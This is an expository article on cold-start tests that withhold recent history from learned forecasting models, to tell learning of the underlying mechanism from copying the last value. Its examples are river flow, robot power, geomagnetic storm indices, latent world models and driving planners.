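# Cold-start tests of learned models: telling knowledge of mechanism from reliance on recent history

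## What a cold-start test withholds and why

A cold-start test withholds some or all of the recent observations that a forecasting model would normally receive. In the ordinary evaluation, or warm start, a model that forecasts a river's flow receives the flow of the past days or weeks along with other inputs such as rainfall. A cold-start test of the same model provides the rainfall but not the past flow.

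Researchers run such tests mostly on learned models, which fit their behaviour to data instead of following equations someone wrote down. Many of the systems these models forecast change slowly. A river's flow tomorrow, for example, is usually close to today's, so a model can score very well by repeating or extending the last few readings. The score alone does not show whether the model has also learned how rain turns into flow, but withholding those readings may.

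### A river after rain

In a simple example, a river basin behaves like a single bucket with a hole near the bottom. Rain fills the bucket, and each day a fixed fraction of the water drains out and becomes the river's flow.

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it evolves. For a pendulum, these are position and velocity. For the bucket, the state is just the amount of water in it, though a real basin needs many more quantities (soil moisture, groundwater, snow). *Forcing* is the outside input to the system, here the rain. The *mechanism* is the rule by which state and forcing determine what happens next. *History* means past observations of the predicted system that a model receives when it makes a prediction, here the readings of a gauge at the basin's outlet. A rainfall record is forcing, however far back it goes, so a cold-start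 test may give the model all of it.

Engineers have a standard notation for this. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, write a system without random disturbances as x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) and y(t) = h(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u the input, y the quantity that the instruments measure, and f the rule that moves the state forward. For the bucket, let S be the stored water, P the day's rain, Q the flow and k the fraction that drains each day:

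S(t+1) = (1 − k) · S(t) + P(t)

Q(t) = k · S(t)

Putting the second line into the first removes the storage and leaves a rule for the flow alone:

Q(t+1) = (1 − k) · Q(t) + k · P(t)

With k = 0.05, the river falls by 5% a day in dry weather, so a model that copies the last gauge reading is slightly wrong on every dry day. It is badly wrong on the day after a storm. Copying is a *shortcut* because it relies on a cue that predicts the answer in the usual data but fails when conditions change. We credit a model with learning the mechanism when it responds correctly to states and forcings absent from its training data, such as a cloudburst larger than any on record.

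The same equation shows why the gauge reading is also a good input. Dividing Q by k gives the storage exactly, so a model with today's reading has the full state and can compute the forecast from it using only the rule and the rain. The shortcut and the mechanism use the same reading, and on most days they give nearly the same forecast.

A model can also estimate the state from past rainfall, by adding up each day's rain after reducing it by 5% for every day since it fell. Less than 5% of the water that was in the bucket sixty days ago is still there, so sixty days of rainfall nearly determine the state without any gauge reading. Withholding the gauge history removes a measurement of the state, but the model may still be able to work out the state, depending on which other inputs it keeps.

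### What copying the last value scores

The *autocorrelation* of a series is its correlation with its own earlier values, and ρ is the autocorrelation at a lag of one time step. A ρ near 1 means the series changes little from one step to the next relative to its overall spread. *Persistence* is the forecast that repeats the last observed value. The usual score, R², is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the series. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

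Suppose the series is stationary, so that its mean, its variance σ² and its autocorrelation do not drift over time. The mean squared error of persistence is then the average of (x(t) − x(t−1))², and multiplying out the square gives

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994), in *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, derive this error for a toy atmosphere in which each value is a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random kick ("red noise"). Dividing by σ² and subtracting from 1 gives the score of copying:

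R² = 2ρ − 1

A slightly cleverer forecast multiplies the last deviation from the mean by some number b. Its error is σ²(1 − 2bρ + b²), which is smallest at b = ρ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²). So the best one-step linear predictor from the last value scores

R² = ρ²

The scores for copying and for the best linear predictor differ by (1 − ρ)², which is tiny when ρ is high. At ρ = 0.95, copying scores 0.90 and the best linear predictor scores 0.9025. At ρ = 0.5, copying scores 0, and below that it does worse than predicting the mean. Copying also gets worse at longer range, because the autocorrelation of red noise over n steps is ρⁿ. With ρ = 0.95, copying is still more accurate than predicting the mean thirteen steps ahead, but less accurate at fourteen.

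In red noise, no predictor that receives only past values can beat ρ². A predictor that also receives the forcing can, and the bucket shows by how much. If the rain on each day is independent of the rain on every other day, the flow is exactly red noise with ρ = 1 − k = 0.95. The scores for forecasting the next day's flow then follow from the equations above:

| What the predictor receives | R² |
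| --- | --- |
| Last flow reading, copied | 0.90 |
| Last flow reading, best weight | 0.9025 |
| Latest day's rain | 0.0975 |
| Latest 14 days' rain, best weights | 0.76 |
| Latest 23 days' rain, best weights | 0.91 |
| Last flow reading and latest day's rain | 1.00 |

All the water in this river comes from rain, but the latest day's rain accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. A model without the gauge reading has to weight 23 days of rain correctly before it does better than copying the latest reading. Training that only reduces average error will first learn to copy, because that one reading, with a weight close to 1, already achieves nine tenths of the score.

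### The power use of small robots

Consecutive measurements of a physical system can be strongly correlated. Abdelmeguid and Hasan (2026), in *Data-Driven Autoregressive Power Prediction for GTernal Robots in the Robotarium*, recorded the electrical power that an 11-centimetre wheeled robot drew in a laboratory at Georgia Tech. The robot ran six motion programmes of about 4.4 minutes each, including random walks, rapid reversals and long stretches at constant speed, which gave 48,000 samples. The autocorrelation between consecutive samples ranged from 0.942 to 0.956 across the programmes, with a mean of 0.949.

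A predictor that received only the robot's current velocities, their absolute values and their rates of change reached an R² of 0.16. Adding a single past power reading raised it to 0.90. The final model, a small neural network with 7,041 parameters, received the velocity inputs and the last five power readings and averaged an R² of 0.90 over the six programmes. For ρ = 0.949, the formulas give an R² of 0.898 for repeating the last power reading, which equals the network's score to two decimals, and 0.901 for the best linear predictor from one reading.

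Abdelmeguid and Hasan attribute the strong autocorrelation to hidden hardware states such as motor heat and wireless traffic, and they may well be right. But the 0.16 is weaker evidence against motion as a cause than it looks, because it is based only on current velocities, like the single day of rain in the table. A longer record of past motion might recover more.

Some of the autocorrelation also comes from how the robot logs data. Its controller polls the power meter ten times a second, but the log records the latest reading thirty times a second. If each reading therefore appears three times, two out of three steps in the log are repeats, and a ρ of 0.949 in the log corresponds to about 0.85 between one fresh reading and the next. Copying would then score about 0.69. These are estimates calculated from the published figures, but they show how much the sampling rate alone can raise a forecast's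 score.

The network's intended uses include simulation and planning, where no meter readings are available, so it takes its own earlier outputs as input. Abdelmeguid and Hasan do not report a separate R² for this mode.

### Where the idea comes from

The most famous test of this kind was done on a horse, Clever Hans, which the Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums and questions about the calendar by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports what happened when he withheld one cue at a time. Shown a card with a numeral on it, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. For addition, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could have known the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with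 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that the questioner made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number.

Pfungst's trials with blinders on the horse Hans are a good model of how to withhold information. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 6% of the trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of those in which he could. Since he wore the blinders in both cases, discomfort could not explain the failures. With smaller blinders, which von Osten had supplied, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeked in more than a third of the trials, and 72% of the answers in those uncertain trials were correct. Other observers had used similar covers that did not reliably block the horse's view, and concluded that he did not need to see anyone.

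System identification, the field that builds models of dynamic systems from their measured inputs and outputs, separates one-step prediction from free simulation. In one-step prediction, the model gets the measured outputs up to now and predicts the next one. In free simulation, it gets only the inputs and uses its own past outputs in place of the measured ones, which produces a rollout. Schoukens and Ljung give a small example of why the two scores differ. Suppose the true system is y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t) + C and the model omits the constant C. In one-step prediction, the error is always C, because each prediction starts from a measured output. In free simulation, the errors add up, reaching Ct after t steps.

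*Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) compares three models of a spring that does not stretch in proportion to the force on it. Their mean squared errors one step ahead were between 0.000058 and 0.000060. In free simulation, their errors were about 0.001, sixteen or seventeen times as large. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) explains more generally that a model's own features are hard to recognise in its one-step output, because every step starts again from measured data.

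Free simulation and a cold start overlap but are not the same. A simulation can start from a correct state and go wrong later, or start from a wrong state and recover. In one of Schoukens and Ljung's simulations, the error spikes sharply at first because they had not estimated the initial state, and then it dies down.

In machine learning, this problem is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, and it lists the Clever Hans effect among the older names for the same thing. The paper describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very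 well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training data (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and no amount of testing on similar pictures could have distinguished them.

Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, prove a version of this for models of nerve cells. If one recorded cell happens to fire exactly when two others fire together, a model that uses only that cell predicts just as well as a model of the true two-cell interaction, and more data of the same kind will not tell the two models apart. They also show that a model without time delays can mask delayed effects in the same way.

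The last value given to a forecaster carries real information about the state, and some of that information may be unavailable from any other source. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise for video generators that build each stretch of video on the one before. It splits what a model can learn about the next stretch into a part that the current input and text prompt already determine and a part that only the past can supply. Zheng, Liu and colleagues hypothesize that training on true history, meaning a correct record of the recent past, teaches a model to take the first part from history as well, because that is easier.

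### Other meanings of "cold start"

The term "cold start" has several established uses, which differ in what information is missing. In commercial forecasting, it refers to a new entity with no record, such as a product that has just gone on sale or a household that has just joined the electricity grid. *TMAML* (Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) formulates the extreme case as a forecast that uses only static information about the entity, such as its product family, and inputs whose future values are already known. The entity's history is missing because the observations do not exist yet, not because anyone has withheld them.

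With language models, "cold start" can mean an empty context window or an empty memory. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026), a cold start is a run in which the model begins each benchmark without the previously collected reasoning strategies that the other runs had.

Climate modellers use "cold start" for a simulation that begins from a default state. A land model started this way has all of its equations but the wrong amount of water in the ground. The documentation of ACME, an American climate-modelling project, warns that a cold start of its land model begins very far out of equilibrium and is "in no way acceptable for science applications". Modellers correct this by running the model until soil conditions settle. ESCOMP's *Spinning up the Satellite Phenology Model*, a guide to a similar land model, sets out a run of 51 simulated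 years to do this.

A cold-start test, as the term is used here, is closest to the empty context window. The system has a recorded past, but the tester withholds some or all of that record from the model. Many researchers who do this call it a history ablation or give it no name.

### Ways to withhold history

There are five basic designs, each with its own limits.

- Retrain without history: the tester fits a new model that never receives past values, as Abdelmeguid and Hasan did with their velocity-only predictor.
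- Remove history only at test time: the model stays as it is and loses an input that it had in training, as in *FutureWorlds* (2026), where a model that predicts video of robot arms kept only its latest frame and an encoding of the opening scene.
- Shorten it: the model gets a briefer record, as in *SceneMemBench* (2026), which compares the full past, the last two seconds and no past at all for six models that generate video of a scene.
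- Freeze it: the history keeps its usual length but nothing in it moves, one of the things that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, did to video models of a swinging lamp.
- Replace it with a false one: the model gets a delayed or damaged record, as when Zheng and colleagues corrupted each past frame with a probability of 0.3 and measured how far the quality of the next frames fell.

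Some studies combine two of these. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) combines retraining with shortening by fitting new predictors to 2, 4, 8 or 20 past frames. It compares two ways of encoding the frames by how much accuracy each loses when the record shrinks from 20 frames to 4. The two losses differed by only 0.015 in normalised error over the first five forecasts, but by 0.089 over a rollout of 44 steps.

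## High scores from repeating the last value: geomagnetic storms and latent world models

Researchers can sometimes detect that a model is copying the last value even when it still receives its full history. Copied forecasts lag behind the observed values, and a 2020 study of geomagnetic storms relied on measuring that lag. Researchers can also score copying on the same test data and compare the result with the model's score, as a 2026 study of learned simulators did.

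### The Dst index

A geomagnetic storm is a large disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field. It usually begins when the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun, carries a magnetic field that points south. That field connects with the Earth's and lets energetic particles in. These particles strengthen the ring current, an electric current that circles the planet, and the stronger current weakens the magnetic field at the ground near the equator.

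The Dst ("disturbance storm time") index tracks the weakening as an hourly average of the disturbance at four observatories near the equator, in nanoteslas (nT). It stays near zero on quiet days. Values below −50 nT indicate a moderate storm, and below −250 nT an extreme one. The index falls steeply during a storm's main phase and climbs back more slowly during the recovery phase.

A common approximation of the index works like the leaking bucket. Wintoft and Wik (2021), in *Exploring Three Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Geomagnetic Predictions*, describe it as a source term and a decay term, after a correction for the pressure of the solar wind:

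dD/dt = W − D/τ

Here D is the corrected index, W is the solar wind's contribution, and τ is the time the ring current takes to decay. The solar wind is the forcing, like the rain, and D is like the stored water. The state of the real magnetosphere takes far more than one number to specify, and *Machine learning applications in the heliosphere* (2026) describes indices like Dst as "compressed projections, not the state itself".

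### Storms forecast hours late

Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020), in *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, trained an LSTM to forecast Dst one to six hours ahead. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. Its inputs were the solar wind's speed, density, magnetic field strength and north–south magnetic field component, plus Dst itself, over the preceding six hours. They used data from 2001 to 2016 and set aside every April, August and December for testing.

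The network did better than copying the last value at every range, and roughly as well as or better than two models that other groups published in 2017 and 2018. The errors below are root-mean-square errors.

| Hours ahead | Correlation, network | Correlation, copying | Error, network (nT) | Error, copying (nT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.974 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.924 | 0.895 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
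| 6 | 0.859 | 0.799 | 9.6 | 11.9 |

The reported errors for copying the last value are probably a little too high. A copied series has almost the same mean as the original, so its errors should average near zero, but Laperre and colleagues report average errors of 2.2 nT at one hour and 2.8 nT at three. Without that offset, copying at one hour would have an error of 4.2 nT and an R² of 0.949 instead of 0.935, so the network would still outperform it, but by less. The corrected R² is within 0.001 of the value given by 2ρ − 1 in the previous section.

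Laperre and colleagues plotted forecasts for three storms from the test set. The one-hour forecasts looked almost perfect. The three-hour and five-hour forecasts had roughly the right shape but came late, and the five-hour forecasts placed the sudden start of a storm five hours after it had happened. A user can learn nothing about the start of a storm from such a forecast that isn't already in the latest reading, and the researchers concluded that the network "effectively fails in its objective".

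Stepanova and Pérez had already seen such delays by eye in 2000, and Wintoft and Wik found them in 2018 by shifting the forecast in time against the observations and recalculating the correlation. The main phase of storms came late in their Dst forecasts, even those made only one hour ahead.

### Measuring the delay

To measure the delay over the whole test set, Laperre and colleagues adapted dynamic time warping, an algorithm from speech recognition that aligns two series even if one is shifted or stretched in time.

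1. Make a grid in which cell (i, j) pairs the forecast for hour i with the observation at hour j. The cost of the cell is the absolute difference between the two values.
2. Working from the first cell, give every cell a cumulative cost C(i, j), which is its own cost plus the smallest of C(i−1, j−1), C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1).
3. From the last cell, trace the cheapest route back to the first. This path pairs every value with at least one value of the other series, never goes backwards in time, and matches the two series at both ends.

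Researchers usually use the total cost to measure how similar the series are. Laperre and colleagues used the path instead. They allowed only cells in which i − j is between zero and a fixed maximum, so that a forecast value can match only an observation from the same hour or earlier. At each step of the path, i − j is the delay in hours, and counting how often each delay occurs shows how late the forecast runs.

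A forecast that copies a two-hour-old reading might look like this in a small storm:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed (nT) | 0 | 0 | −80 | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| Forecast (nT) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | −60 |

The best-matching path pairs the −80 forecast for hour 5 with the −80 observed at hour 3, and the −60 forecast for hour 6 with the −60 observed at hour 4. Both pairs match exactly and have a delay of two hours. Because the path must end at the last observation, it then adds two pairs with shorter delays. These end effects have little effect on the result in a long series. For copied Dst readings, the method put between 98.1% and 99.7% of the path at the expected delay.

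The network's most common delay equalled the forecast range at all six ranges. That delay made up 57.8% of the path at one hour ahead, 35.5% at three hours and 28.0% at five. The second most common delay was always one hour shorter, which Laperre and colleagues take as a sign that the network can predict about one hour into the future.

So the storms in the plots were late by the full range, but the whole test set showed only a tendency towards lateness. The method is also biased towards finding delays. It forbids matches with later observations, so random errors in a punctual forecast can register only as lateness. It also counts quiet hours as well as storms, and when the index barely moves, many alignments fit almost equally well.

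### Copying or missing forcing

Laperre and colleagues blame the autocorrelation of Dst, which is very high for lags of up to seven hours. They suggest removing Dst from the inputs, which would be a cold-start test, but they did not run it. They did try their other suggestion, forecasting the change in Dst from one hour to the next. These changes have an autocorrelation of only 0.31, so repeating the last change as the forecast scores below zero.

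The retrained network reached an R² of 0.40 for the change one hour ahead, 0.15 at two hours and 0.03 at six. For forecasts of two hours or more, the most common delay no longer equalled the forecast range.

At one hour, the forecast is better than the earlier one, even though these scores look far worse. Adding the predicted change to the latest reading gives a forecast of Dst itself with the same error, 3.2 nT, compared with 3.7 nT for the first network. That forecast would have an R² of about 0.97 when measured against the full variance of Dst.

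Autocorrelation may not be the main reason the predicted storms come late, though. The spacecraft that measure the solar wind are about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, towards the Sun, and the wind covers that distance in roughly 30 to 60 minutes. The data set that Laperre and colleagues used removes even this lead by shifting the measurements to the time when the wind reaches the Earth. Five hours before a storm, the inputs therefore contain no measurements of the wind that will cause it.

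Even a model with the exact state and a perfect rule would predict quiet conditions until the disturbed wind arrived, so its five-hour forecasts would show the storm about five hours late. The *ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach with the inputs it is allowed, is low for the start of a storm. Wintoft and Wik estimate that measurements of the wind give no warning of a storm's first phase beyond the wind's travel time, and perhaps one more hour for the main phase. Laperre and colleagues also name this limit and propose measuring the wind from another position. A delay in five-hour forecasts is therefore poor evidence that a model is copying the last value, though a delay in one-hour forecasts is somewhat better evidence.

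### Later Dst models, with and without past Dst

Many later models still receive past Dst. Hu, Camporeale and Swiger (2022), in *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks*, explicitly built copying into theirs. They started from a forecast that repeats the last value, trained further networks on the cases where the earlier ones did badly, and gave more weight to forecasts with smaller estimated uncertainty. On 67 storm periods, the combined forecast had an error of 13.5 nT six hours ahead, significantly better than copying. In the great storm of November 2003, however, copying, which always reproduces a storm's full depth but does so late, predicted the depth of the peak better than the basic network did.

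Better information about the forcing can also improve the forecast. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmic-Ray-Constrained LSTM Model for Geomagnetic Storm Prediction*, added measurements of cosmic rays, which an approaching solar eruption partly blocks one to three days before it reaches the Earth. Their network also received Dst and five other indices of geomagnetic activity. Its error rose from 5.1 nT at two hours to 14.8 nT at 48 hours. The cosmic-ray data raised its 48-hour skill score from 0.178 to 0.224, which is still low. The errors may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because before training Ge and colleagues removed Dst readings more than three standard deviations from the local distribution as outliers, and these could include parts of real storms.

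*Forecasting Geoffective Events from Solar Wind Data* (Guastavino, Bahamazava and colleagues, 2024) directly compares a network with and without past values of the index. The network predicted whether SYM-H, a one-minute equivalent of Dst, would be below −50 nT in the next hour, which is true of about 2.5% of hours. Both versions received 24 hours of solar-wind data, and one also received 24 hours of SYM-H. The score was the share of storm hours caught plus the share of quiet hours classified correctly, minus 1. Over five splits of the data, it averaged 0.874 with past SYM-H and 0.715 without. In one comparison, the network caught 85% of the storm hours with past SYM-H and 66% without it.

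Guastavino and colleagues attribute the gap to storms already under way, when an index that was below −50 nT an hour ago is probably still below it. They write that the model predicted the start of a storm well even without the index. If so, withholding history hurt the model mostly where repeating the last value would have worked. The evidence for this is plots of two periods, so it is weaker than the evidence for the averages.

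Wintoft and Wik's networks estimated Dst for the current hour from 120 hours of solar-wind data and the time of day and year, without any past Dst values. The estimates had an error of 8.8 nT and a correlation of 0.90. In the study by Laperre and colleagues, copying a three-hour-old Dst reading was about as accurate, although the test years differ. Copying a more recent reading is more accurate, and Wintoft and Wik say that adding past Dst would improve every score at short range. But they argue that Dst's high autocorrelation comes mainly from quiet periods and slow recoveries, while the solar wind controls how storms begin and deepen.

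They also tested whether a network could learn a known mechanism from solar-wind data alone. They calculated an artificial index from a published version of the source-and-decay equation and trained networks to reproduce it from real solar-wind data. With a long enough record, one type of network did so with an error below 0.6 nT. Most of the 8.8 nT error on the real index therefore probably has other causes, such as errors in the index, wind measurements from a single point, and processes that the simple equation leaves out.

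| Model | Past Dst as input | Hours ahead | Error (nT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laperre and colleagues | Yes | 1 / 6 | 3.7 / 9.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, storm periods only | Yes | 6 | 13.5 |
| Ge and colleagues | Yes | 2 / 6 | 5.1 / 8.3 |
| Wintoft and Wik | No | 0 | 8.8 |

These errors come from different years and selections of data, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Forecasters also have a practical reason to leave Dst out of their models' inputs. Real-time Dst can contain errors, which carry over into the forecasts. For a Dst forecasting competition, HeroX required entrants to use only solar-wind observations and specified that a solution "may not take Dst as an input".

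### What copying scores in a latent world model

A world model predicts what an agent will observe next from its observations so far and the action it takes. A robot can use one to try out plans before acting. In a *latent* world model, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation or latent, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the next representation rather than the pixels of the next image. Consecutive images are often nearly identical, and so are their representations.

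Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, came across the problem in their own navigation model. The model explained 97.94% of the variance of its target, but copying the previous representation explained 99.62%. The model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

They then measured the score from copying, which they call the persistence floor, for four publicly released models: DINO-WM, Meta's retrained version of DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM. The models predict one step ahead, a step being five simulation frames. The three tasks were moving through a maze (PointMaze), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and getting past a wall (Wall).

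Surazhsky and colleagues ran each model in its own published code on 1,024 windows, or short stretches, of its own validation data. A single pass produced the model's prediction, the true next representation, and the previous representation, which served as the copied forecast. Both forecasts were therefore scored against the same targets. To get error ranges, the researchers resampled whole episodes 10,000 times, because windows from the same episode resemble each other.

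The score is again R², but there are several ways to calculate it, which Surazhsky and colleagues call read-outs. In three of the four models, the encoder divides the image into 196 or 256 patches and describes each with a list of numbers. One can average over the patches before scoring ("pooled"), measure each number's spread around its mean across all patches ("per-patch"), or measure each patch's spread around its mean across all the numbers ("per-dim"). A fourth read-out, which LeWM lacks, covers the agent's physical state.

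Copying the last value had an R² above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, task and read-out. The score varied widely with the read-out. For DINO-WM in the maze, copying scored −0.33 pooled, 0.95 per-patch and 0.98 per-dim. The last two are high partly because they count permanent differences, such as those between a patch of wall and a patch of floor, as variance to explain, and copying always predicts these differences correctly.

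### Lift

To take the floor into account, Surazhsky and colleagues report *lift*:

lift = (model's score − copying's score) / (perfect score − copying's score)

Lift is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does as well as copying the last value, and negative for one that does worse. Weather forecasters have long used this quantity, which they call the skill score against persistence.

Its main advantage is that it does not depend on how R² is normalised. Let A be the model's mean squared error, B the error of copying, and S the variance by which a read-out divides both. Then

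lift = [(1 − A/S) − (1 − B/S)] / [1 − (1 − B/S)] = (B − A)/B = 1 − A/B

so S cancels. If another read-out also multiplies both errors by a constant c, the ratio cA/cB is still A/B. The per-patch and per-dim read-outs are related in this way. Pooling is not, because averaging over the patches first changes the errors themselves.

The average hourly change in Dst is close to zero, so predicting the average change amounts to copying the last reading. The retrained Dst network's R² of 0.40 for the change is therefore also its lift for the index itself, for which its R² would be 0.97.

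Some results for the world models:

| Model and task | Read-out | Model's R² | Copying's R² | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Pooled | 0.888 | −0.331 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Per-patch | 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.94 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Per-dim | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.94 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | Per-dim | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, PushT | Whole representation | 0.992 | 0.810 | 0.96 |
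| DINO-WM with untrained predictor, PointMaze | Per-patch | −0.572 | 0.947 | −28.4 |
| DINO-WM with untrained predictor, PointMaze | Per-dim | 0.542 | 0.984 | −28.4 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Agent's physical state | 0.956 | 0.979 | −1.12 |

Every trained model beat copying on every visual read-out, so these models did more than copy. Because the floors are high, an R² of 0.95 alone could not have shown this. A predictor with random weights, which has learned nothing, scores above 0.5 on one read-out and below zero on another, although its lift is the same on both.

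JEPA-WM's prediction of the agent's physical state in the Wall task is the exception among the trained models. Its R² is 0.956, while copying scores 0.979, so the model's squared error is more than twice as large. The 95% interval for the lift is −1.47 to −0.83, so chance in the choice of episodes does not explain the gap, but a fault in the test code still might. Meta's version of DINO-WM also scored below copying on this read-out, and with an untrained predictor its R² was about −689,000. The original DINO-WM beat copying there, with a lift of 0.82. Surazhsky and colleagues could not explain the −689,000 figure, and they treat the JEPA-WM result as provisional.

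They also added copying the previous frame as a baseline to a table from the original DINO-WM paper, which scores predicted images by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (lower is better). On PushT, copying scores 0.035 and DINO-WM scores 0.007. The four rival methods score between 0.039 and 0.063, all worse than copying. The comparison may be partly unfair to the rivals, because they lose some quality when converting their predictions back into images, while a copied frame loses none. The best rival's score is also close enough to that of copying that noise could explain the gap.

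Surazhsky and colleagues checked 20 recent world-model papers. Of the 14 that reported prediction accuracy, only one also measured a simple baseline such as copying the last value. That paper's model forecast the forces on a real robot 0.4 seconds ahead. On familiar tasks, it had an R² of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for copying.

### Beating copying without the mechanism

Copying the last value is a weak baseline, especially where the series changes quickly. For DINO-WM's pooled read-out in the maze, copying scores −0.33, while the best linear predictor from the last value would score about 0.11 by the formulas in the previous section. Against this stronger baseline, the model's lift falls from 0.92 to 0.87.

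The score from copying the last value also depends on how far ahead the forecast is, and it is hard to guess at long range. In an earlier version of the robot-force study, copying scored 0.65 one step ahead and 0.24 four steps ahead. If the autocorrelation had declined as it does in red noise, the four-step score would have been below zero.

With a latent world model, lift can rise even if the model gets no better at predicting the scene, because the encoder determines what there is to predict. Suppose a model and copying both have a squared error of 1, so lift is 0, and the encoder then adds a step counter to the representation. The model predicts the counter perfectly, so its error stays at 1, while copying is always one step behind and its error rises to, say, 4. Lift is now 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, although the model predicts the scene no better. Surazhsky and colleagues point out this weakness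 and recommend checking a learned target separately.

Even with a fixed target, an average can hide the failure that matters. The first Dst network's five-hour forecasts had a lift of 0.33 and an R² of 0.77, compared with an R² of about 0.69 for the best linear predictor from the last reading. Yet they predicted the start of storms five hours late. A model can gain most of its lift from quiet hours and recoveries, because these far outnumber the first hours of storms.

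A model can also beat copying without knowing the mechanism. If an object moves steadily, extending its last displacement predicts the next position better than repeating the last one, and in chaotic systems a model can repeat a longer pattern from the past. In the Wall task, DINO-WM receives only one past frame, so it cannot extend a trend from earlier frames, but its per-patch lift is still 0.94. Its advantage must come from that frame, the agent's physical state and the action. Using the action correctly would be part of knowing the mechanism. But the validation data come from the same simulated task as the training data, so this score cannot distinguish a rule that would still hold in a new layout from a rule that fits only the familiar layout.

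## Driving planners that lean on the car's own speed

A planner for a self-driving car decides where the car should go next. But researchers often train and score planners by giving them recordings of human drivers and having them predict the paths the drivers took. A car's motion changes little from one moment to the next, so its current speed predicts much of its path, just as the latest gauge reading helps predict a river's level.

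### Predicting a driver's next three seconds

The usual data set for this task, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes, recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore by cars with cameras and laser scanners. The planner outputs six points, one for every half second of the next three seconds, and its error is their distance in metres from the driver's real path. The test is *open-loop*, meaning the planner's output never moves the car. Each prediction starts from where the human driver actually went, however bad the previous prediction was.

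Each error below is the mean of three averages, taken over the points within one, two and three seconds. If a planner gets the direction right but its value for a steady speed is off by 1 m/s, the three averages are 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 metres, and their mean is 1.25 metres. The best planners have errors below 0.4 metres, so the speed they use must be accurate to within about 0.3 m/s.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tried a planner with no camera. Their model, AD-MLP, is a three-layer neural network that receives 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four moments, its current linear and angular velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. They added these inputs in steps.

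| Inputs to AD-MLP | Average error (m) |
| --- | --- |
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 0.49 |
| The same, plus velocity | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the command | 0.29 |

The best camera-based planner in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, VAD, had an error of 0.37 metres. VAD's plans led to slightly fewer collisions than those of their own model (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is two or three samples out of 4,819. They call their model "an impractical toy" and take its score as evidence against the test.

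The command helps partly because it is derived from the path the planner has to predict. It is "turn left" if the driver moves more than two metres to the left during the next three seconds. A navigation system would not announce the start of a turn so exactly. This doesn't explain why AD-MLP performs about as well as VAD, which also receives a command.

### Taking ego status out of existing planners

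Another objection to AD-MLP's use of past positions is that a human driver produced them, not the model. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) dropped the past positions and kept only the command and the *ego status*, which is the car's own velocity, acceleration and turning. They then removed the ego status from two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and kept the cameras.

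These planners work in two stages. The perception stage turns the camera images into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, and the planning stage draws a path through it. Ego status can enter at either stage.

| Planner | Where ego status enters | Average error (m) | Collisions (%) | Kerb collisions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | Both stages | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD | Perception only | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
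| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD | Both stages | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD | Perception only | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Ego status and command, no camera | – | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at the current speed | – | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

Without ego status, both planners had larger errors than a rule that drives straight ahead at the current speed. With ego status, neither had a smaller error than the network without a camera.

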